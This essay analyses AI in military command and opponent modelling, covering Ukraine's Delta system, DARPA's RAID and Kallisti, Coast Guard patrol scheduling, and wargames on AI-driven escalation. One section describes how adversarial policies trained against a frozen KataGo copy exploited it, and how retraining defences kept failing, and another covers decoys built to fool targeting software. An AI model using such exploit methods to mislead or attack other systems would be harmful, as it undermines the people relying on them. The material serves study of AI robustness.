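Johnson describes two ways in which AI could damage mission command. His first fear is that AI will give "strategic corporals" more to judge than they can handle. The US Marine general Charles Krulak coined this term for junior leaders whose choices can have national consequences. The second danger is "tactical generals", who use live information to direct small units from far away. If they do this often, junior officers get no practice making decisions and will not know what to do when the enemy cuts communications.

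The historian Roger McDermott makes the same prediction about generals in a second article for the Modern War Institute. A brigade commander watching drone video can see events that only a platoon leader used to see, and can intervene at once. But an icon on a map does not show that the company's leader has not slept for 48 hours. McDermott cites Aleksandr Svechin, who commanded a Russian regiment in 1915. Headquarters ordered him to stay forward hours after he had begun to withdraw, then reprimanded him for disobeying. A modern network would have delivered the order in time, but it could also have made headquarters more confident that it understood the situation better than Svechin did.

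Ukraine provides some support. *Micromanagement by General Staff and Commander-in-Chief Syrskyi is hindering effective command* (Kyrylenko and Romanenko, 2025) reports that military sources complained in June 2025 that the General Staff and the commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, were slowing critical decisions by interfering in the work of the headquarters that run the front. But their complaint came about seven months before the launch of Mission Control, and the Soviet habit of close control is decades older than Delta. Svechin's superiors had only field telephones and still interfered. Live video makes it easier for a general to interfere if he is already inclined to, but this evidence cannot show that it creates the inclination.

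A general also has time to watch only a small share of strikes. Delta records about 6,600 hits a day. A commander who spent three hours a day directing strikes by video, at five minutes each, would control 36, or about 0.5%. Most crews would never notice interference on that scale, but it may still do harm because generals are likely to pick the most important fights.

AI could remove that limit. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre, told Hunder that the goal is a single operating system that recommends decisions at every level, from front-line units to strategic command. Such a system could give every crew a recommendation based on headquarters' priorities without a general having to watch. Crews could in theory refuse, but a crew that refused often might have to explain itself to superiors who can see its results on a dashboard. The points scheme already does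 something similar by setting how many points each target is worth. In both cases, the decision to fire moves down to the crew, while the decision about what is worth hitting moves up the chain of command.

Jamming weakens central control, because a crew that loses its connection has to decide alone. Ukrainian units face jamming daily, which gives their commanders a strong reason to delegate. The PLA does not face the same pressure in peacetime, and an exercise in which the network always works would make central control look better than it is. Chinese planners could test central control by cutting the links halfway through an exercise and comparing how units with and without delegated authority perform.

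Germany, which is set to be the first NATO country to use Delta, may offer a cleaner comparison. Mukhina (2026), in *Germany set to be first NATO country to use DELTA*, reports that Berlin will adapt the system for its own forces, without access to Ukraine's combat data. The German army inherited the Prussian tradition that produced mission command, so Soviet habits will not explain it if German generals also begin to direct platoons once they can see them on a screen.

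## RAID and Kallisti: modelling a human opponent

A live map such as Delta can show a general where the enemy's vehicles are, but not what the enemy commander plans to do with them. Staffs have always had to estimate that themselves. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds ambitious research for the US military, has tried to get software to do it. From 2004 to 2008, its RAID programme worked on predicting the moves of fighters in city streets, at first half an hour ahead. Kallisti, for which DARPA sought proposals in 2025, has the much larger aim of predicting how adversaries will behave on national security matters.

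### Six things to know about an enemy

Suppose an enemy colonel must take a battalion across a river over either the northern or the southern bridge, and the defending commander wants to predict which. The commander needs an opponent model, which represents what the enemy knows, wants and is likely to do.

| What to represent | In the colonel's case |
|---|---|
| What the opponent can see | Drones have found the guns at the northern bridge but not those at the southern one |
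| What the opponent believes | The colonel thinks, wrongly, that the southern bridge is too weak for tanks |
| What the opponent values | Crossing by Friday matters more to the colonel than avoiding losses |
| How much risk the opponent takes | The colonel prefers a fairly safe crossing to a gamble with a bigger prize |
| How the opponent errs | The colonel tends to repeat whatever worked last time |
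| What the opponent expects you to do | The colonel expects the defender to move more guns north |

An error in any row can make the prediction wrong. A defender who knows that the southern bridge is strong, but forgets that the colonel thinks otherwise, will prepare for an attack that the colonel has already ruled out. The last row is difficult because its reasoning can continue indefinitely. If the defender guards the north because the colonel usually goes north, a colonel who foresees this will go south, and a defender who foresees that will guard the south. Each step reverses the prediction, so a model that reasons one step too many or too few will predict the wrong direction.

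Kott and Ownby (2015), in *Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning*, add morale, culture, supplies and terrain to the list. They also distinguish the enemy's most dangerous course of action, which would in theory serve it best, from its most likely one. The colonel's best option may be a night crossing in the south, but a tired battalion that has never trained at night will probably cross in the north at dawn.

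Good marks from reviewers are poor evidence that a planning program can model an opponent. Kott and Ownby describe CADET, an earlier program that used fixed rules to fill in the details of army battle plans. When one unit had to pass through another's lines, for example, CADET assumed that any enemy artillery in range would fire, and scheduled a response. Nine officers graded plans by CADET and by human staffs without knowing which were which. CADET's plans averaged 4.2 out of 10 and the human plans 4.4, and the officers never felt that CADET neglected the enemy. Yet the program did not look ahead and could not reason about deception.

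Theory of mind is the human skill of working out what someone else believes and intends. When DARPA (2019) launched a programme on human-machine teams, it described this skill as inferring a person's unobservable beliefs and goals and using them to predict what that person will do. An enemy tries to prevent such inferences, unlike a teammate, who usually wants to be understood.

### How often people choose the better option

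The simplest opponent in game theory always takes the option with the highest payoff. Real people choose worse options some of the time, and they make cheap mistakes more often than expensive ones. The quantal response model, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey set out in 1995, expresses this in one formula. The probability that the opponent chooses option *a* is

P(*a*) = exp(λU(*a*)) / Σ exp(λU(*b*)),

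where U(*a*) is the value of option *a* to the opponent and the sum runs over all the options *b*. The number λ (lambda) measures how strongly differences in value affect the choice. Suppose the northern bridge is worth 2 to the colonel and the southern one is worth 1.

| λ | Chance of going north | Chance of going south |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

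At λ = 0 the colonel chooses at random, and as λ grows the colonel comes closer to always making the best choice. A defender who assumed the colonel would always choose best would put every gun in the north. If λ is actually 1, and the colonel doesn't find out where the guns are, the battalion will cross unopposed in the south about one time in four. The model also makes worse mistakes less likely. If a ford worth 0 were added, the colonel at λ = 1 would choose it only 9% of the time, compared with 24% for the southern bridge.

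The formula covers only one row of the table, the opponent's errors, and treats them as random. Everything else has to go into U, so someone must decide what each bridge is worth to this colonel, given what the colonel sees, believes, wants and expects. λ also depends on the scale of the payoffs. Doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling λ, so a value that fits one problem won't necessarily fit another.

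### A column in the north

An enemy can also choose what the defender sees. Suppose that the main attack is equally likely to come in the north or the south, and then a drone spots a column of vehicles in the north. If the attack is coming in the north, the chance of seeing such a column is 0.8. If it is coming in the south, the chance is 0.2, because some vehicles use the northern road anyway. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance of a northern attack as

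(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.80.

But an enemy who plans to attack in the south may send a column north as a feint. If such feints raise the second likelihood from 0.2 to 0.6, the probability of a northern attack falls to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6), or 0.57. The drone video is the same in both cases, and only the defender's opinion of the enemy has changed. If the enemy nearly always stages a feint before a southern attack, the second likelihood might be 0.95. The column then becomes slight evidence of a southern attack, and the probability of a northern one drops to 0.46.

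A defender can also be too suspicious. One who assumes a 0.6 chance of a feint against an enemy that never feints will treat a strong warning as a weak one. The choice between 0.2 and 0.6 depends on whether the enemy knows about the drone, whether it can spare a column, and what it would gain if the feint worked.

### How RAID estimated fear, feints and moves

RAID (Real-time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision-making) was software that advised the commander of an infantry company fighting guerrillas in a city. Alexander Kott managed the programme at DARPA and wrote most of the published accounts of it with colleagues, so the evaluations come from people with a stake in its success. The software used a three-dimensional map that included doors, windows and floors, along with data on each side's weapons and speeds. *Tools for Real-Time Anticipation of Enemy Actions in Tactical Ground Operations*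 (Kott and Ownby, 2005) describes three kinds of reasoning.

To estimate an enemy team's state of mind, the software used a network of probabilities linking actions to emotions and goals. For example, a team that keeps withdrawing from fights is more likely to be afraid, and a frightened team is more likely to stay where it is. The software also ran simulated fighters, or "ghosts", faster than real time. It fitted the simulation to what the team had already done to narrow down the team's likely state of mind, then ran the ghosts forward to see what the team might do next. Parunak, Brueckner and colleagues developed this method to infer fear as well as plans, since observers see only outward behaviour.

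A second module looked for deception. As the defender at the river has to, it compared the observations with what the enemy would have to give up to attempt a trick and what the enemy would gain if it worked. It also estimated where fighters might be hiding.

For movement, the software took a unit and one of the commander's goals, and built the sequences of actions by which the unit could reach that goal. It then added the enemy's possible countermoves and the replies to them, and grouped all of these into clusters. The number of possible courses for the test battles had more than 10,000 digits, so the software searched for the best moves among a fairly small number of clusters, which took far less computing than searching through every individual move. An updated forecast took two minutes on average.

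Because each side's best move depends on the other's, RAID's predictions about the enemy relied on assumptions about what its own side would do. Those assumptions also served as recommendations, so an intelligence tool became a tool for choosing a course of action as well. Kott and Ownby wanted every estimate of deception to come with its likelihood, its assumptions and links to the evidence, which would let a commander check the estimate.

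### RAID against four experts

DARPA tested the first version of RAID in two sets of computer wargames in 2005. *Reading the Mind of the Enemy* (Ownby and Kott, 2006) describes the design. The American side had 18 teams of four soldiers and five armoured vehicles, and the insurgents had 20 teams of three. The same commander played each battle twice, several days apart, once with RAID and once with a staff of two intelligence experts and two operations experts. Five experienced wargamers played the insurgents without knowing whether the commander was using RAID or the staff. The score rose with progress towards the objective and enemy killed, and fell with losses among civilians and the commander's own soldiers.

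| | First trial | Second trial |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of games | 9 | 9 |
| Pairs in which RAID scored higher | 6 | 5 |
| Average score with RAID | 82.0 | 75.5 |
| Average score with the staff | 79.2 | 72.3 |
| Reported statistical significance | 92.6% | 81% |

Neither result is statistically significant at the usual 95% level. In the first trial, two of the nine pairs accounted for 86% of RAID's total margin, and its average lead in the other seven was half a point. If each pair were decided by a coin toss, RAID would still win at least 11 of 18 about 24% of the time. The trials are therefore weak evidence that RAID beat the staff of four experts, but better evidence that it roughly matched them, which was DARPA's goal for the first year. A company commander does not normally have such a staff during a battle, so even matching one would be useful.

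RAID's clearest advantage was in predicting where enemy teams would go. On average, the staff's predictions missed by about twice as much as RAID's. In some games RAID placed 19 of the 20 enemy teams to within one building. It was much less impressive at spotting deception. Of the nine feints the insurgents attempted, RAID identified four and the staff three. Ownby and Kott give no figure for false alarms.

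RAID and the staff mostly identified the same demoralised teams, but RAID did so 10 to 15 minutes sooner. In one game it labelled a team on the commander's flank "cowardly". The commander pressed on without reinforcing the flank, and the team never attacked. However, the organisers had told certain insurgent teams which emotions to act out, and acted fear may be easier to recognise than a fighter's real fear.

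The scores come from trials in which both sides could see every unit on the map, as in chess, so RAID did not yet have to find enemy units. Commanders also had to follow its general recommendations, so the trials tested the software's advice but could not show whether a commander would notice bad advice.

*Approaches to Validation of Information Fusion Systems* (Kott and Milks, 2016) reports later trials in which the commander began with information on only 20–25% of the opposing force. To measure accuracy, the researchers drew a circle around each estimated position and widened all the circles until they contained half of the enemy's real positions. This radius was 76 metres or less in 60% of RAID's estimates and 115 metres or less in 60% of the staff's.

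That advantage matters in a street battle, but the measure ignores the half of the enemy that was harder to find, which may include the team waiting in ambush. Kott and Milks accept that counting 60% of the enemy instead of half could lead to different conclusions. The staff also had to draw their estimates by hand, about every 15 minutes, while RAID logged positions for every minute. A fighter on foot covers the 39-metre difference in about half a minute, so some of the gap may reflect slow drawing rather than poor judgement.

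In *Kinetic and Cyber*, Kott, Buchler and Schaefer (2015) give another reason for the staff's errors. The experts often settled on a pattern they had learned earlier and discounted evidence against it, much as the crew of the Vincennes did with the airliner's altitude. This led to gross errors against insurgents who kept changing their methods. Staffs that conferred more also tended to have a less accurate picture. Kott and colleagues suggest that talking used up attention, but confusing battles may have given the staff more to discuss.

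The US Army then tried RAID with real soldiers and vehicles at Fort Monmouth in New Jersey, where a company commander used it on the move. Kott and Milks describe this test but give no results. According to Wikipedia's draft article *Real time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision making (RAID)*, military agencies had funded 18 projects on an offshoot of the software by 2021, though the draft is a weak source. That funding would show continuing interest, but not that any commander has relied on the software in combat.

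### Random patrols for the Coast Guard

Opponent models have had more practical use in guarding ports and airports. A security game is a mathematical model in which a defender with too few guards to cover every target chooses how to patrol, and an attacker watches the patrols before choosing a target. Suppose one boat guards a ferry terminal worth 6 to an attacker and a fuel pier worth 3, and the boat stops any attack where it is present. If the boat keeps to a timetable, the attacker can strike the empty site and gain at least 3. If the boat chooses its site at random each day, guarding the terminal two-thirds of the time, the attacker gains only 2 on average from either site.

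The US Coast Guard began using PROTECT, a program that plans patrols in this way, in Boston in April 2011. Shieh, An and colleagues believe it was the first real-world use of the quantal response model (*PROTECT in the Ports of Boston, New York and Beyond*, 2012). Earlier programs, including one that schedules air marshals on flights, had assumed a perfectly rational attacker. By 2016 the Coast Guard was also using PROTECT in New York, Los Angeles and other ports, according to *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016).

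The researchers had no record of attacks from which to estimate λ, so they relied on Coast Guard experts, who ruled out both a purely random attacker and a perfect one. This led to a range of 0.5 to 4, and the team chose 1.5 because it gave the best average result across that range. In simulations, patrol plans based on λ = 1.5 did better throughout the range than plans designed for a perfect attacker. They also held up better when crews did not follow them exactly. A plan for a perfect attacker leaves several targets equally attractive, so any lapse is likely to expose one of them. But the simulated attackers followed the quantal response formula, so these tests could not show whether real terrorists do.

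The evidence from the port is encouraging but inconclusive. Before PROTECT, patrols were scarce on one day of the week and crews visited valuable targets irregularly. Both patterns disappeared afterwards. A Coast Guard team that plays terrorists judged that deterrence had improved. With no extra boats, crews also began to report illicit activity, of which there had been no documented reports before. But they received better guidance on how to patrol at the same time, so the schedule may not explain all of the improvement. *Human-Agent Decision-making* says that only one system of this kind, which schedules patrols on the Los Angeles metro, had undergone a true field evaluation.

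A Coast Guard user asked whether the scheduling program had a fault, because no patrol in 60 test schedules began at 4 a.m. or 4 p.m. If each patrol starts at a random hour, any given hour has about an 8% chance of never coming up in 60 draws, so about two of the 24 hours should be missing. An intelligence officer studying an enemy's patrols could easily mistake two such gaps for a plan.

### Kallisti's larger aim

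DARPA announced a programme called Theory of Mind in December 2024 and renamed it Kallisti a month later, according to The Sociable's *An algorithmic Apple of Discord* (2025). The new name refers to the golden apple that, in Greek myth, led to the Trojan War. In the public summary of its solicitation, *Kallisti* (2025), DARPA asks for an "algorithmic theory of mind" that models an adversary's beliefs about the situation, the adversary's risks and rewards, and its strategies for bringing about the future it wants. Algorithms and human experts would then explore possible courses of action in a simulation, far more broadly than is possible now.

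The list covers much of what the defender needed to know about the colonel, but for a different purpose. RAID showed a company commander where to expect fighters, whereas Kallisti is meant to help national security officials find the best ways to deter adversaries or give them incentives, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Wanted* (2025). Proposals were due in April 2025. Public information about Kallisti comes mainly from the solicitation and related notices, which describe goals but contain no test results.

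*Thoughts on Five Years at ICT*, from the USC Institute for Creative Technologies, looks back on research for DARPA's programme on human-machine teams. It lists two persistent challenges, scaling up and choosing the depth of recursion, meaning how many rounds of "they think that I think" to compute. Both are likely to be harder when modelling a government than when modelling a team, because a government consists of many people who also model one another.

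### Too few decisions to learn from

RAID's developers could run 20 to 30 wargames in two weeks and repeat the exercise every six months, but nobody can rerun a leader's decision to invade a neighbour that way. Even for street fighting, Kott and Milks found very few real battles with reliable enough data on what the enemy had done.

Small samples leave λ almost undetermined. Suppose a leader has faced five comparable choices, each between options worth 2 and 1, and took the better one four times. The best-fitting λ is about 1.4. But a leader who tossed a coin would do at least that well 19% of the time, and a leader with λ = 3, who picks the better option 95% of the time, would still make at least one mistake in five choices 22% of the time. The record therefore barely distinguishes random choice from careful strategy. The estimate also depends on analysts knowing which option looked better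 to the leader at the time, and they may be inferring that from the choice itself.

A language model can generate a prediction about almost any leader, but it adds no new decisions to the historical record. Wargames with human players do add new decisions, though the players are seldom the leaders in question. Physical limits also made RAID's task easier. A team on foot can cover only a limited distance in 30 minutes, and its direction reveals more of its goal as the battle goes on, whereas a head of state can reverse a decision in one telephone call.

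### Mirror-imaging

Analysts who know little about an opponent often assume that the opponent sees and values things as they do, which is called mirror-imaging. PROTECT's evaluation in Boston contained a mild form of it. A risk-analysis company valued the targets by factors such as economic damage and loss of life, and the researchers, as a first step, assumed that the attacker would gain exactly what the defender lost. But a terrorist might care more about how a fire would look on television.

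Suppose the fuel pier in the earlier example, worth 3 to the Coast Guard, is worth 9 to the attacker for that reason. The attacker can then expect to gain 6 from the pier and 2 from the terminal, and at λ = 1.5 will choose the pier more than 99% of the time. The model, however, predicts that the attacker is equally likely to choose either site. Changing λ would not fix the prediction, because λ describes random mistakes and this attacker is making none.

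Despite the error, the Coast Guard's expected loss is still 2 by its own valuation, because the patrol plan had already limited the damage at both sites. Shieh and colleagues saw something similar in simulations, where random errors in the attacker's payoffs did not hurt the defender. The protection weakens once the defender starts to rely on the prediction. If the Coast Guard became convinced that attackers wanted the terminal and kept the boat there nine days in ten, it would lose an average of 2.7 in an attack on the pier.

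Deterrence has no such safety margin, because a threat works only if the opponent fears the threatened harm. Suppose an invasion is worth 5 to a leader, and the threatened sanctions would cost the country 8. An analyst who assumes the leader feels the whole cost values invading at −3 and not invading at 0, and so predicts a 5% chance of invasion at λ = 1. If the leader feels only a quarter of the cost, invading is worth 3 and the chance is 95%.

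Kallisti's summary does refer to the adversary's own risks and rewards, so DARPA has at least included the problem in its specification. The human experts who would help estimate them may still share the same blind spots. DARPA could test for this by collecting predictions before events from the model and from several groups of specialists, including people who grew up under the government concerned, and then comparing the scores. That would work for frequent decisions, such as how a government responds to a naval patrol, but it would take decades for wars.

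### Opponents who find out

The wargamers never knew when they were facing RAID rather than the human staff, and said afterwards that they could not tell. This made the comparison fair, but it also gave them no chance to adapt to RAID. In a long war, insurgents might capture a device that runs the software, or notice which behaviour makes the Americans leave a flank open. They could then order a team to hang back as if afraid, wait for RAID to label it "cowardly" and the Americans to leave that flank open, and attack.

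In their research agenda, Kott and Ownby warned that an enemy might exploit pattern-seeking software to deceive the side using it. Kott and Milks add that an enemy who feeds such a system false information can partly predict its mistakes, and that the results could be catastrophic for the side that trusts it. At the river, a colonel who learns that the defender reads every northern column at 0.80 has a good reason to send one as a feint. The defender should then lower the figure to 0.57 or less, but will probably discover this only after the first feint has succeeded.

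PROTECT is less exposed because it is designed for an attacker who is watching. An attacker who knows that the boat has a two-thirds chance of being at the terminal still can't tell where it will be tomorrow. A commander can use randomness in the same way when acting on predictions. If the software is right about timid teams nine times in ten, a commander who always ignores those teams lets the enemy get through reliably by acting timid. Keeping a small reserve behind some of the flanks they face, chosen at random, takes a little strength from elsewhere but makes feigning timidity much riskier.

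## Modelling a machine opponent: exploits, decoys and fast escalation

RAID and PROTECT both modelled people. If the colonel at the river relies on software to pick a bridge, the defender has to predict what the software will recommend and whether the colonel will follow it. The software may be easier to predict than the colonel, because the defender might get hold of a copy and test it thousands of times. But it may react faster than any person and miss a warning that any officer would understand.

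### What to find out about the software

Much of what the defender wanted to know about the colonel has a counterpart in the software.

| What to represent | In the colonel's software |
|---|---|
| Objective | It ranks crossings by the hours they save and ignores losses |
| Training data | It learned from summer exercises and has never met a flooded river |
| Sensors | It sees drone video but hears no radio traffic |
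| Reaction time | It revises its advice ten seconds after the video changes |
| Update schedule | Its maker sends a new version once a month |
| Operator's deference | The colonel follows its first choice nine times in ten |

The last row can determine whether the other five are useful. Suppose the defender predicts the software's choice correctly 95% of the time. If the colonel follows the software 90% of the time and otherwise takes the other bridge, the defender will predict the colonel's choice correctly 86% of the time. If the colonel follows it only half the time, that falls to 50%, which is no better than guessing.

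An army can copy an opponent's AI model, which it can't do with a human officer, by capturing a device that runs the model or downloading a published version. For example, the PLA has sought DeepSeek's language models, and American analysts can download the same ones. The PLA may have retrained its copy on secret data, which would make the public version a less reliable guide to how that copy behaves.

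League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, point out that every instance of a model has the same biases. They suggest that knowing which models an adversary uses, and for which problems, may help predict its decisions. In Napoleonic wargames they ran with language models, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. A person who had lost an army that way would probably try something else in the next game, but software with fixed weights can repeat the mistake until someone changes it. Some programs choose partly at random, which makes individual moves harder to predict but does not remove a bias.

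### Playing safe and playing the opponent

Game theory distinguishes a strategy that no opponent can exploit from one that takes advantage of a particular opponent's habits. Suppose someone playing rock-paper-scissors chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. A rival who picks among the three at random with equal probability will break even on average against this player or any other. A rival who always plays paper will win half the rounds and lose a quarter, gaining an average of 0.25 points per round if a win adds one point and a loss subtracts one. But always playing paper is easy to exploit, because an opponent who notices can play scissors and win every time.

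Picking rock, paper and scissors equally often is a Nash equilibrium strategy. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a strategy's exploitability is how much more the best counter-strategy wins against it than it would if both sides played perfectly. Always playing paper has an exploitability of 1, and the equilibrium strategy has 0.

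Many game programs learn by self-play, playing huge numbers of games against themselves. Idealised versions of self-play lead to an equilibrium, but real programs for complex games only approximate one. A program can therefore beat every human champion and still have a large weakness that no human has found.

### How a weak program beat KataGo

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones and capture each other's stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest public Go program at the time, played far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs, called adversarial policies, solely to beat it.

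The attacker played game after game against a frozen copy of KataGo. It could not read KataGo's weights, but while planning a move it could query the copy for its likely reply. The first attacker learned to get KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. It won 99.9% of games against a version of KataGo that did not search ahead. Its training used 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's.

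Wang and colleagues then blocked that trick with a fixed rule and trained a new attacker. It led KataGo to build a large ring of stones, which KataGo failed to protect until it was too late. The attacker won more than 97% of games when KataGo searched far enough ahead to play at a superhuman level, and still won 72% when KataGo examined ten million steps for each move. Training the attacker took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

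Most amateurs could beat the attacker at Go. Its trick also worked on other strong Go programs that it had never trained against, so an army with only a rough copy of an enemy's software might still find a useful exploit. Human experts learned the trick too and beat the programs without a computer's help.

KataGo's errors also differ from those in the quantal response model, in which mistakes are random and serious ones are rare. KataGo made a game-losing mistake nearly every time the attacker set up the right position. A defender who fitted the quantal response model to KataGo's ordinary games would conclude that KataGo almost never blunders.

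### Three defences and a new attack on each

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions like those in the attack. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. The retrained KataGo beat the original attacker but lost to new ones. One attacker used a different trick, getting KataGo to give away two stones needlessly, and won 91% of games against the strongest network from the end of 2023. Another used a larger ring and won 56% against a network from May 2024, even though the developers had added examples of the latest attacks to its training and KataGo was searching very deeply.

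For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The final KataGo beat the attackers from earlier rounds, but a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% of games at a moderate search depth. The third defence replaced KataGo's neural network with a different type, which also lost to ring attacks.

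These defences still had some value. When the program from the nine rounds searched four times as far ahead, the attacker needed slightly more than four times as much training. In war, that might delay an attack until after the next software update. But human amateurs quickly learn to defend against the ring once someone explains it, while the programs learned to resist one version and lost to the next. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes this weakness, because a program that only meets opponents that reason as it does is unlikely to explore strange positions.

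Nobody appears to have published a similar test of a later KataGo network, so it is unclear whether the best Go programs of 2026 still have this weakness. Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game-playing still has flaws, research shows* (2026) describes a related problem in Nim, a children's matchstick game with a known perfect strategy. It reports that learning patterns was not enough to master the game, and that more abstract representations might help.

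KataGo also had no human supervisor. Someone watching the game could have noticed the ring and stepped in, as a drone pilot can when the guidance software locks on to the wrong object. This safeguard works only if the person can see what is happening and has time to act.

### Stratego and hidden information

Commanders rarely see the whole enemy force. In this respect, Stratego is closer to war than Go, where players can see every stone. Each Stratego player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10³³ possible ways, and learns an enemy piece's type only when it fights one of their own.

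In 2022, DeepNash, a program from Google's DeepMind, became the first to play Stratego at the level of human experts, though the best humans were still better. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that DeepNash learned an approximate Nash equilibrium through self-play and did not search ahead.

Ataraxos overtook them three years later. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) reports that Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in the game's history, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses and knew that the program would not adapt to him. Training it cost a few thousand dollars, compared with millions for earlier industrial efforts.

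Ataraxos uses one neural network to propose moves and estimate who is winning, and another to predict the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, it generates several likely arrangements of those pieces, simulates its candidate moves against each, and shifts towards the moves with the best results. The prediction network was trained on Ataraxos's games against itself, so its predictions assume that opponents play like Ataraxos. Intelligence analysts call the error of assuming that an adversary thinks as you do mirror-imaging. The assumption does less harm here because Ataraxos is designed mainly to play well against any opponent, and does not need a model of Niemeijer's particular style.

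A 20-game match is still a much weaker test than the one KataGo failed. KataGo also beat top humans, but researchers found its weakness by training a program against a copy of it. The matches that showed Ataraxos to be superhuman were against people. Ataraxos randomizes its starting arrangement, which should make it harder to exploit, but measuring how much harder would require an attacker trained against it.

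Progress has continued in faster games. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, June 2026) describes a program that plays a real-time strategy game with hidden information. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the program beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

Sokota and colleagues think their methods could help with many strategic decisions for which someone can build a fast, accurate simulator. Building one may be possible for a duel between a missile and a ship's defences. It is much harder for a campaign, because the enemy doesn't have to follow the simulator's rules and a government can change its aims halfway through.

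### Tyres on bombers and painted jets

Armies have long used decoys to fool people, and now they also try to fool software. In 2023, satellite images showed car tyres on the wings and bodies of Russian bombers. The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack* suggested that the tyres could break up an aircraft's heat pattern and confuse cruise missiles that match sensor images to stored ones, but said nobody knew how well this worked.

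The following year Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, mentioned tyres on aircraft in a discussion of AI and targeting. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* treated the remark as confirmation of Russia's purpose, but Business Insider reported that Moore did not specifically mention the Russian aircraft. Her remark makes the explanation more plausible, but it is not evidence that the tyres saved any aircraft.

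The tyres did not protect the bombers in Operation Spider's Web, Ukraine's June 2025 drone attack on Russian air bases. SlashGear's *Why Do Some Russian Fighter Jets Have Tires On Wings?* attributes this to the way Ukraine carried out the attack and still considers the theory sound. Tyres should make little difference to a pilot steering a drone by video, who can still recognise the bomber underneath. The attack is therefore weak evidence of how well tyres work against a missile that has to recognise its target on its own.

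Russia also painted the outlines of fighter jets on its airfields. Justin Bronk, an air-power specialist at RUSI, thought they were probably meant to fool Ukrainian attack drones with simple cameras and image recognition (RUSI's *Russia painted fake fighter jets at its airfields, new satellite images show* (2024)). People had recognised the outlines as paint in satellite images, but a cheap drone might not. If ten drones chose targets at random among ten real jets and ten painted ones, about five would hit painted ones.

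A decoy that fools one drone will probably fool others with the same software until their makers update it. If Ukraine could retrain its drones within a week of finding the paint, Russia would gain a week, but the same paint might work for months if the drones' makers updated them twice a year. The attackers also have to notice that something is wrong, which is difficult when a drone's last image shows something its software has labelled as an aircraft.

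Vehicles controlled by remote human operators were easier to exploit than autonomous ones in a tabletop game between small American and Russian forces, described in *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020). A remote operator needs a working radio link, which an enemy can attack without having to deceive the operator.

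### A blockade that nobody understood

Fooling an enemy's software can win an engagement, but in a crisis each side also needs the other to understand its warnings. RAND, an American research organisation, examined this problem in a wargame published in 2020 as *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. In the scenario, China was the dominant power in East Asia, and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to counterbalance it. All four had autonomous weapons and AI. An article from Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation recounts the main moves.

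| Move | What followed |
|---|---|
| An American cyberattack cuts a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's central AI system | It has little effect because the carrier is not very modern |
| American and Japanese ships exercise near disputed islands with their missile defences on full automatic | China watches |
| On its AI's instructions, China sends one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port | The Americans see no point in it, and the blockade fails |
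| China begins unrestricted submarine operations and sinks an unmanned Japanese cargo ship | The United States and Japan send anti-submarine forces |
| China shoots down unmanned anti-submarine aircraft | The United States and Japan sink a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths |
| China fires missiles at the American and Japanese fleets | The fleets suffer casualties and withdraw; China declares victory |

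The game ended there, but the American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers next. Yuna Wong, who led the study, said in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that her team had wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anyone caring, but that the game changed once people died.

On the American and Japanese side, people made most of the decisions and machines did much of the fighting. China gave more decisions to AI but still had people in its ships and submarines. RAND considered the Chinese arrangement more likely to lead to escalation, because machines can act before anyone intervenes and because a counterattack kills people, which creates pressure to retaliate. The American and Japanese arrangement was safer, but it let China decide when to escalate.

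RAND also found that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. In the Sasakawa account, misunderstanding looks at least as important as speed. A blockade takes days, so the Americans had time to think about the lone destroyer, but they still could not work out what it meant. The first deaths came when the side whose humans were in charge sank the submarine.

RAND described the study as exploratory, and the outcome of a single game depends heavily on who plays it. The study had no matching game in which humans made all the decisions, so it cannot show how much of the escalation was due to machines. Neither country had widely deployed such systems, so the designers and players had to assume how the machines would behave.

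### Why software can miss a warning

RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those meant to calm a crisis. Suppose a destroyer fires one shot well ahead of an approaching ship. A human captain would take this as a warning, since a crew trying to hit the ship would have aimed at it. Software on the approaching ship might record the shot as hostile fire that missed.

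The warning can fail at several points. The ship's sensors may not pick up what makes the shot a warning, such as a radio message sent with it. Better sensors would fix this problem but not the others. The training data may contain plenty of attacks but few warning shots. Even if the software labels the shot correctly, its objective may give no weight to avoiding a war. The software may also return fire within two seconds, before the destroyer has finished its message.

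A newer system might do better at some of them. A language model can read a diplomatic statement and relate it to a ship's movements, which the narrow systems of 2020 could not do. That is useful in a headquarters with minutes to spare, but a missile-defence system that has to respond in seconds may never use one.

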